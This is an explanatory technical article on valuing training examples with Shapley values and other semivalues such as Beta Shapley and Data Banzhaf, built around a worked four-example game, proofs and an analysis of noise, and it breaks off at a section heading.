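# Data valuation without the efficiency axiom: Beta Shapley, Data Banzhaf and other semivalues

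## How training examples are given values, and what efficiency requires

Data valuation assigns a number to each example in a training set, such as a labelled photograph or an email marked as spam, to measure how much it contributes to the trained model's performance. The best-known method uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing what a group earns among its members. It is the only rule that satisfies four axioms. One of them, efficiency, requires the numbers to add up to the performance of the model trained on all the data. Kwon and Zou (2022) say in *Beta Shapley* that efficiency is not essential in machine learning, and Wang and Jia (2022) note in *Data Banzhaf* that it is more controversial than the other three axioms.

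Two groups working in parallel brought the Shapley value to data valuation in 2019. Jia, Dao and colleagues (*Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, 2019) were working with one of the largest hospitals in the United States to build a market where patients submit part of their medical records and analysts pay to train a model on them. They needed a way to split the payment among the patients. Ghorbani and Zou (*What is your data worth?*, 2019, published that June as *Data Shapley*) wanted an equitable measure of each example's worth and also tried it on several other tasks.

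Ghorbani and Zou used Shapley values to find wrong labels. They flipped 600 labels in a set of 3,000 emails and 100 labels in each of two sets of 1,000 images, trained a different kind of model on each set, and then inspected the examples from the lowest value upwards. Ranking by Shapley value found the wrong labels with the fewest inspections. They also used the values to choose data from a set of skin-lesion images gathered by web search. They deleted the images with negative values, weighted the rest by value and retrained the model, and its accuracy on expert-made images rose from 29.6% to 37.8%.

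Of these uses, finding bad labels requires only that the examples be ranked correctly, worst first, while splitting a payment requires amounts. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, describe a case that requires amounts, in which retailers pool their records of what people browse and buy and want to attribute the value of the joint model back to each retailer's data. Ghorbani and Zou were more cautious about money than their title suggests, writing that they do not propose paying people exactly by the value of their data.

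### Utility, coalitions and a game with four examples

The training set N contains n examples. In game theory terms, each example is a player and any subset S of N is a coalition. The utility U(S) is the performance score of a fresh model trained only on S, usually its accuracy on held-out test data. The marginal contribution of example i to a coalition S that does not contain i is the change in utility when i joins, U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S).

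Ghorbani and Zou stress that an example's value depends on the learning algorithm, the score and the rest of the training set. *The surprising amount of arbitrariness in Shapley-value data valuation* adds that many of the choices a practitioner has to make in valuing data lie outside the learning task, and that the values are sensitive to them. Two training runs on the same data can also score differently, but for now we treat each U(S) as one fixed number.

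An invented game illustrates the definitions. Its training set has four examples, a, b, c and d, and utility is the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, over a model that always makes the same guess.

| Coalition size | Utility of each coalition |
|---|---|
| 0 | empty set 0 |
| 1 | a 12, b 6, c 6, d 6 |
| 2 | ab 18, ac 14, ad 14, bc 18, bd 18, cd 12 |
| 3 | abc 22, abd 22, acd 20, bcd 20 |
| 4 | abcd 24 |

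Example a is the most useful on its own, but it overlaps with c and d. The pair ac, for example, scores 14, not the 18 it would score if the separate gains from a and c added. Example b complements c and d. The pair bc scores 18, although the separate gains from b and c add up to only 12.

The simplest way to value an example is to remove it from the full training set and see how far the score drops. This is the leave-one-out value:

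LOO(i) = U(N) − U(N∖{i})

The leave-one-out value is 24 − 20 = 4 for a and b, and 24 − 22 = 2 for c and d. These values sum to 12, half of what the full training set achieves, because the other three examples can partly replace whichever one is removed. If two records are identical and the model gains nothing from the second copy, removing either one leaves the score unchanged. Both records then get a leave-one-out value of zero, however much the model depends on having one of them.

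The Shapley value looks at coalitions of every size:

φ(i) = (1/n) · Σ [U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S)] / C(n−1, |S|)

The sum runs over all coalitions S without i, and C(n−1, |S|) is the number of these coalitions that are the same size as S. The formula averages the marginal contributions of i within each coalition size, then averages the results across sizes, so that each size carries equal total weight.

Example a adds 12 to the empty set, the only coalition of size zero. It adds 18 − 6 = 12 to b, 14 − 6 = 8 to c and 8 to d, an average of 9.33 for coalitions of size one. For pairs, it adds 22 − 18 = 4 to bc, 4 to bd and 20 − 12 = 8 to cd, an average of 5.33. It adds 24 − 20 = 4 to the coalition of all three others. The mean of 12, 9.33, 5.33 and 4 is 7.67.

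| Example | Joining none | Joining one | Joining two | Joining three | Shapley value | Leave-one-out value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 12 | 9.33 | 5.33 | 4 | 7.67 | 4 |
| b | 6 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| c | 6 | 6.67 | 4 | 2 | 4.67 | 2 |
| d | 6 | 6.67 | 4 | 2 | 4.67 | 2 |
| Sum | 30 | 32.67 | 21.33 | 12 | 24 | 12 |

Before rounding, the Shapley values sum to 24, the utility of the full set. The column for coalitions of three repeats the leave-one-out values. Example a has a higher Shapley value than b only because it contributes more when added to the empty set. Example b contributes more in the two middle columns, and they tie in the last.

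Jia and colleagues give a second interpretation of the formula, which explains why the values add up to the right total. Suppose the examples are added one at a time in random order, and each is credited with the change in score when it is added. An example's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. In the order a, b, c, d the credits are 12, 6, 4 and 2. In the order d, c, b, a they are 6, 6, 8 and 4. The credits sum to 24 in both orders, and in every other order, because the changes always add up to the difference in score between the full set and the empty set. The Shapley values are averages of these credits, so they also sum to 24.

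### The four axioms

Linearity means that if one utility is a weighted sum of two others, each training example's value under it is the same weighted sum of its values under the other two. Test accuracy is an average over test examples, so a training example's value for the whole test set is the average of its values for the individual test examples. Jia and colleagues also like linearity because, when several applications use the same data, one can work out the shares for each application separately and add them.

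The null player axiom assigns a value of zero to an example that never changes the score of any coalition. Kwon and Zou, and later Wang and Jia, state it in a stronger form, in which an example that adds the same amount c to every coalition's score has the value c. The stronger form also fixes the scale of the values, because doubling them all would keep the zeros at zero but change c to 2c.

Symmetry gives equal values to interchangeable examples, which are those that can be swapped for each other without changing any coalition's score. In the game, c and d are such a pair (ac and ad both score 14, bc and bd 18, abc and abd 22). The simplest case in real training data is two copies of the same record from different suppliers, and both copies receive the same value.

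Efficiency requires the values of all the examples to sum to U(N) − U(∅), the gain from using the full training set instead of no data, as in *From Points to Coalitions* (Xiao, Dou and colleagues, 2025). Jia and colleagues call the same condition group rationality and, like many others, set U(∅) to zero and write the total as U(N). *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) points out that this changes no marginal contribution, because it subtracts the same amount from every score. The U(∅) term does matter when U is raw accuracy. On a test set split evenly between two classes, a constant guess already scores 50%, and the Shapley values divide only the accuracy that the data add to that.

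The data valuation literature uses "efficient" in at least three senses. The efficiency axiom takes its sense from game theory, where a division is efficient if it hands out everything there is to share, however long it takes to compute. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (2026) uses the word in its everyday sense, to describe a fast method for computing a value that violates the efficiency axiom. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, use the statistical sense, where an efficient estimate has a small error for the number of samples it takes.

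Computing the Shapley value exactly requires the utility of all 2ⁿ coalitions, so the game above takes 16 scores and a training set of thirty examples would take more than a billion. In practice, researchers use sampling. Ghorbani and Zou draw random orders, average the change in score as each example is added, and stop going through an order once its score is close to that of the full set. The changes in any complete order sum to the total, so the sampled averages do too, apart from the small amount lost by stopping early. One algorithm by Jia and colleagues uses the efficiency axiom by estimating only the differences between pairs of examples' values, then using the known total to set the level of all the values. It needs on the order of n(log n)² utility evaluations, compared with n² log n for plain sampling of orders.

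Efficiency fixes the sum of the values over the whole training set, but not over smaller subsets. In the game, the Shapley values of a and c sum to 12.33, and those of b and c sum to 11.67. Yet the pair ac scores 14 and the pair bc scores 18, so picking the pair with the larger sum would give the worse model. Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, trace a practical failure to this. Near-duplicates, or examples all from one class, can have similarly high values, so choosing the highest-valued examples may give a set no better than a random one.

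### Why the uniqueness result needs efficiency

The usual proof that only the Shapley value meets all four axioms shows the role of efficiency. Any utility function is a weighted sum of simple games, each of which scores 1 for a coalition that contains every member of some fixed group T and 0 for any other. In each game, the examples outside T are null players and get zero, while those inside T are interchangeable and get equal values. Efficiency requires the values to total 1, so each member of T gets 1 divided by the size of T. By linearity, an example's value under the original utility function is the weighted sum of its values in the simple games. Without efficiency, the members of T still get equal values, but the other axioms don't determine how large those values are when T has two or more members. When T is a pair, the Shapley value gives each member ½, but the leave-one-out value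 gives each member 1, because removing either one reduces the score to 0. Leave-one-out values can therefore add up to more than the total score, as well as less.

The uniqueness result holds even though a practitioner has only one utility function and the axioms range over all conceivable ones. *Uniqueness of the Shapley value* (1989) proves that it is enough to impose efficiency, symmetry, null player and additivity on the game in hand, its subgames (the same game with only some of the players counted), and the sums and differences of these. The null player axiom is needed because a broad class of rules is efficient, linear and symmetric. *Characterizing the ELS Values* (2025) deals with this class, which includes equal division (6 points to each example in the game above).

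Jia and colleagues prove that scaling up the leave-one-out values to add to the right total breaks linearity, because the scaling factor changes with the utility. In the game, the factor is 2 and the scaled values are 8, 8, 4 and 4. Suppose a second score gives 4 points to any coalition that contains a, and nothing to the rest. On that score alone, a gets 4 and no scaling is needed, so a's values on the two scores add to 12. If the scores are added first, the leave-one-out values are 8, 4, 2 and 2 and the total to match is 28, so the factor is 1.75 and a gets 14.

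Ghorbani and Zou state the uniqueness result differently, and their version is wrong. They leave out efficiency and claim that any valuation satisfying null player (in the weaker form), symmetry and additivity must be the Shapley formula with an arbitrary constant C in place of 1/n. The slides for Ghorbani's talk *Equitable Valuation of Data* repeat that it is the only data value with these three properties. But the leave-one-out value has them too. If an example never changes any score, removing it from the full set doesn't change the score, so its value is zero. If i and j are interchangeable, the full set scores the same without i as without j, so their values are equal. The value is also additive, because it is the difference between two scores and the scores are additive. No constant turns the Shapley value into the leave-one-out value, since in the game a has a higher Shapley value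 than b but the same leave-one-out value. Ghorbani and Zou nevertheless dismiss leave-one-out because they say it fails these conditions.

The mistake may come from counting axioms. Shapley's own list, as given in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Shapley value*, also has three, but the first combines two requirements. It says that whenever the utility depends only on the members of some group T, their values sum to U(T). When T is the whole training set, this is efficiency. If one player is null, the axiom also applies to the group of all the others, which has the same utility as the whole set, so the null player's value must be zero. Ghorbani and Zou kept only the null-player requirement but cited Shapley's theorem, which needs both. Their appendix also sets C to 1/n!, but the average over orders requires 1/n. In the four-example game, their constant would share out 4 points instead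 of 24.

Neither error affects their experiments, because the algorithm averages marginal contributions over random orders and so estimates the true Shapley value. But their argument that their three conditions for equity rule out the leave-one-out value fails. A family of other values also meets those conditions, and efficiency is the only one of the four axioms that excludes them.

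## Semivalues: the values left when efficiency is dropped

Game theorists described this family of values four decades before anyone applied it to training data. In *Value Theory Without Efficiency*, a 1979 discussion paper that became a journal article in 1981, Dubey, Neyman and Weber set out to find every rule that keeps Shapley's axioms other than efficiency. They wanted to measure a player's prospects in a particular role in a game rather than to divide anything, and they remarked that efficiency is a natural requirement for fair division.

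By their theorem for a fixed number of players, every semivalue on a training set of n examples has the form

ψ(i) = Σ q(s) · m(i, s), with s running from 0 to n−1

Here m(i, s) is the average marginal contribution of example i to the coalitions of size s that do not contain it. The weights q(0), …, q(n−1) are non-negative and sum to 1, and any such weights give a semivalue. In the four-example game, m(a, s) takes the values 12, 9.33, 5.33 and 4, and the Shapley value weights each of them by ¼. So choosing a semivalue for a training set means choosing a probability distribution over coalition sizes, and Tian and colleagues define semivalues directly through such a distribution.

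The C(n−1, s) coalitions of size s share q(s) equally, so each has weight p(s) = q(s) / C(n−1, s). Kwon and Zou, like Wang and Jia, use these single-coalition weights multiplied by n in their formulas.

### Why the axioms leave only the size weights

Linearity makes the value of example i a weighted sum of the utilities of the 2ⁿ coalitions. For any coalition S without i, we can define an artificial utility that is 1 for S and S ∪ {i} and 0 for every other coalition. Adding i never changes this utility, so the null player axiom gives i a value of zero. The weights on U(S) and U(S ∪ {i}) must therefore sum to zero, which means the two utilities affect the value of i only through their difference, the marginal contribution of i to S.

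Symmetry requires the values to move with the labels when the examples are relabelled. Since relabelling can turn S into any other coalition of the same size, all coalitions of one size must carry the same weight, whichever example is joining. The stronger null player axiom then makes the weights sum to 1, which leaves n−1 free numbers.

The steps so far allow negative weights. To rule them out, Dubey and colleagues need monotonicity, the axiom that if no example ever lowers the utility, no example has a negative value. Suppose the utility is 0 for coalitions of up to s examples and 1 for all larger ones. An example changes this utility only when it joins exactly s others, so every example has the value q(s). No example lowers the utility, so by monotonicity q(s) cannot be negative.

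The theorem needs monotonicity for a second reason. Dubey and colleagues do not assume the null player axiom, only the weaker condition that when utilities add up, each example's value is what it adds. If a utility scores 1 for coalitions that contain all of some group T and 0 for the rest, monotonicity implies that any example i outside T has a value of zero. The value of i cannot be negative, because the score never falls when an example joins. The number of members of T in the coalition, minus the score, also never falls, so the value of i under this difference is not negative. Since i has a value of zero under the count alone, its value under the score cannot be positive either. The 1979 proof skips this step and treats linearity and symmetry as enough to leave n free numbers. They are not enough, since equal division is also linear and symmetric, but the theorem still holds.

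Data valuation papers differ on whether they assume monotonicity. *Robust Data Valuation with Weighted Banzhaf Values* (Li and Yu, 2023) and *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) both assume it. Kwon and Zou leave it out, as does *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024). Wang and Jia also leave it out and allow any real weights in their theorem, although they credit the theorem to Dubey and colleagues.

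If the definition of a semivalue omits monotonicity, twice the Shapley value minus the leave-one-out value counts as one. Suppose a model scores 1 when trained on all four examples and 0 otherwise. Each example then has a Shapley value of ¼ and a leave-one-out value of 1, so the combined rule gives it −½, even though adding it never lowers the score. The Shapley, Beta, Banzhaf and leave-one-out values all have non-negative weights, so the omission matters only for claims about all semivalues. Non-negative weights still allow negative values, for instance for a mislabelled example that lowers most coalitions' scores.

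### The size weights and the four-example game

| Value | Weight q(s) on coalitions of size s | Weights on sizes 0, 1, 2, 3 when n = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 1/n | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ |
| Banzhaf | C(n−1, s) / 2ⁿ⁻¹ | ⅛, ⅜, ⅜, ⅛ |
| Beta(α, β) | C(n−1, s) · B(s+β, n−1−s+α) / B(α, β) | 20/35, 10/35, 4/35, 1/35 for Beta(4,1) |
| Leave-one-out | 1 if s = n−1, otherwise 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |

B is the Beta function. The Shapley weights are uniform, and the Banzhaf weights are binomial, like the number of heads in n−1 tosses of a fair coin. The Beta weights are beta-binomial, like the number of heads when the coin's bias is itself drawn from a Beta distribution.

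According to *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (2025), the Shapley value gives every coalition size the same total weight, while the Banzhaf value gives every coalition the same weight. Most coalitions are mid-sized, so the Banzhaf weights, added up by size, form what *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) describes as a bell shape. The bell is narrow when the training set is large. With 1,001 examples, coalitions of between 469 and 531 examples receive about 95% of the Banzhaf weight, compared with about 6% of the Shapley weight.

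In the four-example game, the Banzhaf value of a is (12 + 3 × 9.33 + 3 × 5.33 + 4) / 8 = 7.5.

| Example | Shapley | Banzhaf | Beta(4,1) | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7.67 | 7.5 | 10.25 | 4 |
| b | 7 | 8 | 7.31 | 4 |
| c | 4.67 | 5 | 5.85 | 2 |
| d | 4.67 | 5 | 5.85 | 2 |
| Sum | 24 | 25.5 | 29.26 | 12 |

The Banzhaf value ranks b above a, reversing the Shapley order. Example a contributes more than b to the empty set, but b contributes more to sets of one or two examples, where the Banzhaf value puts three quarters of its weight. Beta(4,1) widens a's lead over b because it puts more than half its weight on the empty set. Kwon and Zou favour small coalitions because contributions to large ones are harder to tell from noise. Only the Shapley values sum to 24, the utility of the full set.

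Wang and Jia derive a formula for the gap between two examples' values that shows how the order can change. Rearranged for single-coalition weights, it is

ψ(i) − ψ(j) = Σ [p(|S|) + p(|S|+1)] · [U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S ∪ {j})]

where the sum runs over the coalitions S that contain neither i nor j. Two weights appear because each comparison between U(S ∪ {i}) and U(S ∪ {j}) counts twice, once when i or j joins S and once when each joins a coalition that already contains the other.

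For a and b, there are four such coalitions. Replacing b with a raises the utility by 6 when S is empty, lowers it by 4 when S is c or d, and makes no difference when S is cd. The Banzhaf value weights each comparison by ¼, so the gap is (6 − 4 − 4) / 4 = −0.5. The Shapley value weights the comparison where S is empty by ⅓ and the comparisons where S is c or d by ⅙ each, so the gap is 2 − 1.33 = 0.67.

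Four is the smallest number of examples for which the Shapley and Banzhaf rankings can differ. With three examples, the Shapley weights on single coalitions of sizes 0, 1 and 2 are ⅓, ⅙ and ⅓, while the Banzhaf weights are all ¼. The difference between two examples' values depends on these weights only through the sums of neighbouring weights, which are ½ and ½ in both cases. The differences, and so the rankings, are the same under both values for any utility.

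### Every semivalue as a mixture of weighted Banzhaf values

A semivalue can also be defined by a probability w instead of a coalition size. If each example other than i joins a coalition independently with probability w, the expected marginal contribution of i to that coalition is the weighted Banzhaf value of i. When w = 0.5, every coalition is equally likely, which gives the Banzhaf value. When w = 1, all the other examples join, which gives the leave-one-out value.

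For semivalues that apply to games of every size, Dubey and colleagues prove that this construction covers everything. Each one is a mixture of weighted Banzhaf values, and exactly one probability distribution P on the interval from 0 to 1 produces it:

p(s) = ∫ tˢ (1−t)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ˢ dP(t), with t running from 0 to 1

The semivalue of example i is its average marginal contribution over many random subsets of the other examples. For each subset, a probability t is drawn from P, and each other example joins with probability t.

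Dubey and colleagues also describe this in terms of arrival times. Each example other than i arrives at a uniformly random moment between 0 and 1, and i arrives at a moment drawn from P. If P is also uniform, all orders of arrival are equally likely, and i's average marginal contribution over those orders is its Shapley value.

For Beta(α, β), the density of P is proportional to t^(β−1) · (1−t)^(α−1). Kwon and Zou attach α to 1−t, rather than to t as textbooks usually do, so a large α favours small coalitions. Li, Liu and colleagues print this density with the signs of both exponents reversed, which cannot be right because the resulting function has no finite integral once α or β reaches 2. On average, a coalition contains a fraction β/(α+β) of the other examples, or one in five for Beta(4,1). If α and β are equal and grow together, P concentrates around 0.5 and the values approach the Banzhaf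 value. If only β grows, they approach the leave-one-out value.

The mixture form shows where the order of a and b changes. As a function of w, their weighted Banzhaf values are

a: 12 − 8w − 4w² + 4w³

b: 6 + 12w − 18w² + 4w³

Example a's value minus example b's is 2(1−w)(3−7w). Example a is ahead when w is below 3/7, or about 0.43, and example b is ahead from there until they tie at w = 1. The Banzhaf value uses w = 0.5, just past the crossing point, so it ranks b higher. The Shapley value averages the difference over all values of w. Example a leads by up to 6 points when w is small and never trails by more than 1.14, so its average lead is 0.67.

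### Probabilistic values and proper semivalues

The mixture form requires one distribution P to serve for every n, which the size weights alone do not ensure. If someone adds a record to the training set that never changes any coalition's score, it seems reasonable that the other examples should keep their values. Dubey and colleagues build this requirement into their definition of a game, and Li and Yu state it as a separate axiom, consistency.

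Once the useless record is there, each old coalition exists in two versions, one with the record and one without. An example contributes the same amount to both. Its value stays the same if the old weight equals the sum of the two new ones:

pₙ(s) = pₙ₊₁(s) + pₙ₊₁(s+1)

Some weights satisfy all the axioms for one n but cannot satisfy this equation. Li and Yu's counterexample has three examples, with all the weight on coalitions of size one. Each example can join two such coalitions, so each coalition has a weight of ½. When a useless fourth example is added, the new weights for sizes 0 and 1 must sum to zero because the empty set had no weight, and those for sizes 2 and 3 must sum to zero because pairs had none. Since weights cannot be negative, all four must be zero. But the weights for sizes 1 and 2 must sum to ½, so no suitable weights exist. Kwon and Zou use a rule of this kind, which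 they call LOO-First, as a baseline in their experiments. It values each example by its average contribution to coalitions of size one.

Li and Yu call the rules that satisfy the axioms for each n separately *probabilistic values*, and keep the word *semivalue* for those that are also consistent. They note that some papers, such as Wang and Jia's, use "semivalue" for the larger class. Kwon and Zou's definition is equally broad. The broad usage has precedent, since Dubey and colleagues use "semivalue" both for rules on one fixed set of players and for rules on all finite games. The meaning of "probabilistic value" varies too. As *A Note on Multinomial Probabilistic Values* explains, the game theorist Robert Weber introduced the term for rules that need not be symmetric, so the weight on a coalition could depend on who was in it and not just on its size.

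The Shapley, Banzhaf and leave-one-out values are semivalues in the narrow sense. So are the Beta and weighted Banzhaf values, as long as their parameters stay fixed when n changes.

Witter, Liu and Musco (2025) encountered the difference when designing an algorithm in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*. They were explaining the predictions of decision trees, so their players were input features instead of training examples. Earlier fast methods for Shapley and Banzhaf values treat part of a tree as a small game among the features that matter there and ignore the rest. This works only if removing useless players leaves the other values unchanged. Witter and colleagues needed another approach because they wanted a method for arbitrary size weights. The Beta and weighted Banzhaf values in their experiments do meet this condition, because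 both are consistent.

Dubey and colleagues give two proofs that consistency leads to a distribution on the interval from 0 to 1. One starts with the weight on the largest coalition for each n. For n = 1, 2, 3 and 4, this weight is 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼ under the Shapley value, and 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛ under the Banzhaf value. Consistency then determines every other weight by repeated subtraction. With two examples, the weight on the empty set is 1 − ½ = ½. By a classical theorem, if a sequence starts at 1 and all these subtractions give non-negative results, its terms are the averages of 1, t, t², t³ and so on under exactly one probability distribution for t. This distribution is P.

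The other proof treats the weights as the chances that a random coalition contains particular examples. Consistency allows this coalition to be extended to an infinite sequence of examples, and symmetry means that their order doesn't matter. De Finetti's theorem then implies that the coalition behaves as if someone drew a coin's bias from a distribution, P, and tossed the coin independently for each example to decide whether to include it.

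### How efficiency fixes every weight

Kwon and Zou's Proposition 3 states that two semivalues are identical if their values have the same sum for every utility. They take it from a theorem by Dov Monderer and Dov Samet. It also has a short proof, which uses a utility that is 0 for sets of up to s examples and 1 for larger sets. Every example then has the value q(s), the weight on size s, so the values sum to n · q(s). Two semivalues with the same sum for this utility must therefore have the same weight on size s. This is true for every s, so the two semivalues are identical.

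Efficiency requires the sum to be 1 in each of these games, because the full set scores 1 and the empty set scores 0. Every q(s) is therefore 1/n, which gives the Shapley value. So efficiency constrains more than the total. It also determines how much small and large coalitions count, and therefore whether a or b ranks higher.

Kwon and Zou suggest that a practitioner's prior knowledge about the total could single out one semivalue. But this requires knowing what the total should be for every utility, and the right total in a single game does not determine the weights. In the four-example game, the weighted Banzhaf value with w of about 0.565 also sums to 24. It gives a 6.92, b 7.76, and c and d 4.66 each, so b ranks above a even though the total is correct.

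Another theorem by Dubey and colleagues limits the sum for some semivalues. If adding an example never lowers the score, the sum is at most the gain from the full training set multiplied by the maximum of P's density. That maximum is 1 for the Shapley value and 4 for Beta(4,1). For the Banzhaf and leave-one-out values, all of P is on a single point, so P has no density, and no fixed factor works for training sets of every size. With 1,001 examples and a score that jumps from 0 to 1 when the 501st example joins, the Banzhaf values sum to about 25 and the leave-one-out values sum to 0. If the score jumps only when the last example joins, the leave-one-out values sum to 1,001.

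## Why efficiency is called unnecessary, and why noise is said to make it harmful

Critics of efficiency argue that people who use data values don't need them to add up to a fixed sum. They also argue that the equal weights on subset sizes that come with efficiency let chance variation in a few training runs change the ranking.

### Whether anyone needs the sum

Kwon and Zou, and later Wang and Jia, argue that efficiency is unnecessary. Utility in machine learning is usually a score such as accuracy, with no direct link to money. Many uses of data values, such as finding wrong labels, depend only on the ranking. Multiplying every Shapley value by the same positive number changes the sum but not the ranking, so they conclude that values with a different sum can be just as useful for identifying poor data.

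*DeRDaVa* (2023) explains the premise about money in terms of transferable utility, meaning gains such as profits that players can pass to one another. Efficiency is desirable for such gains, but nobody needs to transfer a model's accuracy. The hospital data market is an exception, because the money analysts pay has to go to someone. Jia and colleagues defend efficiency by arguing that any rational group of users would expect to share out everything their data earns.

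A total can also matter when no money changes hands. In *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025) value sources of preference data, the comparisons between two responses to a prompt that developers use to adjust a language model's behaviour. They list efficiency among the reasons for the Shapley value's popularity, since it attributes the whole improvement over the base model to the sources. Tian and colleagues consider efficiency less relevant to machine learning, but grant that a full breakdown makes the values easier to interpret.

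Kwon and Zou add that the sum of the values may not be verifiable in practice. But checking it takes only two scores, one for the model trained on all the data and one for the baseline with no data, and practitioners normally have both.

The premise about rankings is slightly too strong. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* distinguishes between adding up the values of a group, using an example's rank, and removing the lowest-valued fraction of the data. Of these, only adding up requires amounts, but some other uses also need more than a ranking. Ghorbani and Zou deleted the images with negative values, which requires a meaningful zero. Wang and Jia rescale the values to run from 0 to 1 and use them to weight training examples, so the relative gaps matter. Neither use requires the values to add up to a particular sum.

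Rankings also have limits. Tian and colleagues' argument implies that, with 20 examples, a utility can change in 1,048,555 independent ways without changing any Shapley value, so two utilities can have the same Shapley values but different best subsets. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (2025) warns that switching between two reasonable scores, such as accuracy and the F1-score (which balances missed cases against false alarms), can produce very different rankings. These problems also affect other semivalues, so they don't count for or against efficiency.

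The rescaling step is the weak point. Doubling the Shapley values doesn't change the ranking because the relative weights on the coalition sizes stay the same. The step therefore shows that the ranking doesn't depend on the size of the sum, but it doesn't show that the ranking would stay the same if coalition sizes were weighted unequally. Banzhaf values are not rescaled Shapley values, and in the four-example game they rank b above a.

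Someone who needs only a ranking can therefore compute Shapley values and ignore their sum. Preferring another semivalue requires a reason to think that weighting all subset sizes equally ranks the examples badly. Beta Shapley and Data Banzhaf both give noise as that reason.

### How noise in a few runs enters the values

Equal weight on each size means very unequal weight on each coalition. With 20 examples, the weights on single marginal contributions are:

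| Size of the coalition an example joins | Number of such coalitions | Shapley weight on each | Banzhaf weight on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/20 | 1/524,288 |
| 1 | 19 | 1/380 | 1/524,288 |
| 2 | 171 | 1/3,420 | 1/524,288 |
| 10 | 92,378 | 1/1,847,560 | 1/524,288 |
| 18 | 19 | 1/380 | 1/524,288 |
| 19 | 1 | 1/20 | 1/524,288 |

In a dataset of 20 examples, the Shapley value weights example i's marginal contribution to the other 19 examples 92,378 times as heavily as its marginal contribution to any one set of 10 of them. If the training run on all 20 examples or the run without example i happens to go badly, the error can't be averaged out over other sets of that size, because there are none.

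Suppose we train once on every coalition, and each score contains an independent random error e(S) with standard deviation σ. If the score for example i alone is one point too high, the Shapley value of i rises by 1/20 of a point and each of the other 19 values falls by 1/380. If the score for everything except i is one point too high, the value of i falls by 1/20 and each of the others rises by 1/380. In both cases the changes sum to zero.

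The same cancellation happens for every run except two:

Σ φ(i) = [U(N) + e(N)] − [U(∅) + e(∅)]

So the only noise in the Shapley total comes from the full-data run and the empty-set run. An error in either run shifts all 20 values equally, by 1/20 of the error, so it cannot affect the ranking. The noise that can change the ranking comes in through the size weights.

For two examples i and j, the error in the gap between their Shapley values is

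Σ [e(S ∪ {i}) − e(S ∪ {j})] / [19 · C(18, |S|)]

where S runs over the coalitions that contain neither. The denominator is 19 when S is empty and when S contains all the other 18 examples, and much larger in between. Four runs therefore produce 94% of the variance in the gap: i alone, j alone, everything except i and everything except j. The other 524,284 runs that affect the gap produce the remaining 6%.

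The standard deviation of the error in the gap is about 0.11σ for the Shapley value, 0.003σ for the Banzhaf value and 1.41σ for the leave-one-out value. The Banzhaf and leave-one-out values both violate efficiency, so dropping the axiom can make the error either smaller or larger than Shapley's, depending on the weights.

Whether an error of 0.11σ matters depends on how far apart the true values are. If σ is one percentage point and the 20 examples together raise accuracy by 40 points, the average Shapley value is 2 points. The noise could then reverse the ranking of two examples whose values differ by 0.1 points, but hardly ever of two that differ by 0.5. The Banzhaf value has much less noise, but the gaps between its true values may also be smaller, because two examples can differ less in their effect when each is added to many others. Wang and Jia's safety margin accounts for this by considering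 only pairs that the true utilities clearly separate.

Very small coalitions cause another problem, even when training has no randomness. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* gives the example of an analyst who fits an ordinary least squares regression with 100 variables to 1,000 records. With fewer than 100 records, the regression has no unique solution, so the analyst must choose another way to score those coalitions, perhaps by using a different kind of regression or treating them as if they were empty. The Shapley value puts 10% of its weight on contributions to such coalitions, Beta(4,1) puts about a third, and the Banzhaf value puts almost none.

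### Two different things called noise

The noise Kwon and Zou study exists even when training is deterministic. They keep one example fixed and treat the others as random draws from a population, so the example's marginal contribution varies with the others drawn. Wang and Jia point out that the experiments in *Beta Shapley* use only deterministic learners such as logistic regression, which give the same score each time they are trained on the same data. They instead study noise from training, keeping the data fixed and varying the random seed, which determines the model's starting weights and the order in which it processes the data.

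Suppose we are valuing one email in a spam filter's training set of 3,000. We would see training noise if we retrained on the same 3,000 emails with a different seed. Kwon and Zou's variation is how much the email's value changes when we replace the other 2,999 with a fresh sample from the same source.

Someone cleaning this training set has little reason to worry about which other emails might have been in it, because they only need to know how this email affects the set they have. The variation matters more to a buyer who wants a value that holds for other datasets. The distributional Shapley value is meant for that purpose, since it measures an example's contribution relative to a population of data instead of one fixed dataset. Training noise is a nuisance in both cases, and averaging over seeds reduces it, but repeated runs on the same data can't remove the variation that Kwon and Zou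 describe.

The two kinds of noise also require different weights, and a change meant to reduce one kind can increase the other. To limit the kind they study, Kwon and Zou give small coalitions more weight. With 20 examples, Beta(4,1) raises the weight on joining the empty set from the Shapley value's 0.05 to 0.17. If training noise has the same standard deviation σ in every run, this increases the error in the difference between two examples' values from 0.11σ to about 0.26σ, because the runs on single examples count for more.

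Variation in the surrounding data doesn't always overwhelm the Shapley value either, even though the value gives every coalition size equal weight. In their 2026 analysis of dataset valuation, Tamine and colleagues keep one owner's dataset fixed, draw the other owners from a common population and assume that utility is a smooth function of the pooled data. With I owners, the fixed owner's Shapley value has a main term of order log(I)/I, provided that the dataset differs from the population in a way that affects utility. This term doesn't depend on which other owners are drawn. The remaining error is of order 1/I on average, so it shrinks relative to the value as owners are added, but only about as fast as 1/log(I).

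### Rankings that change with the random seed

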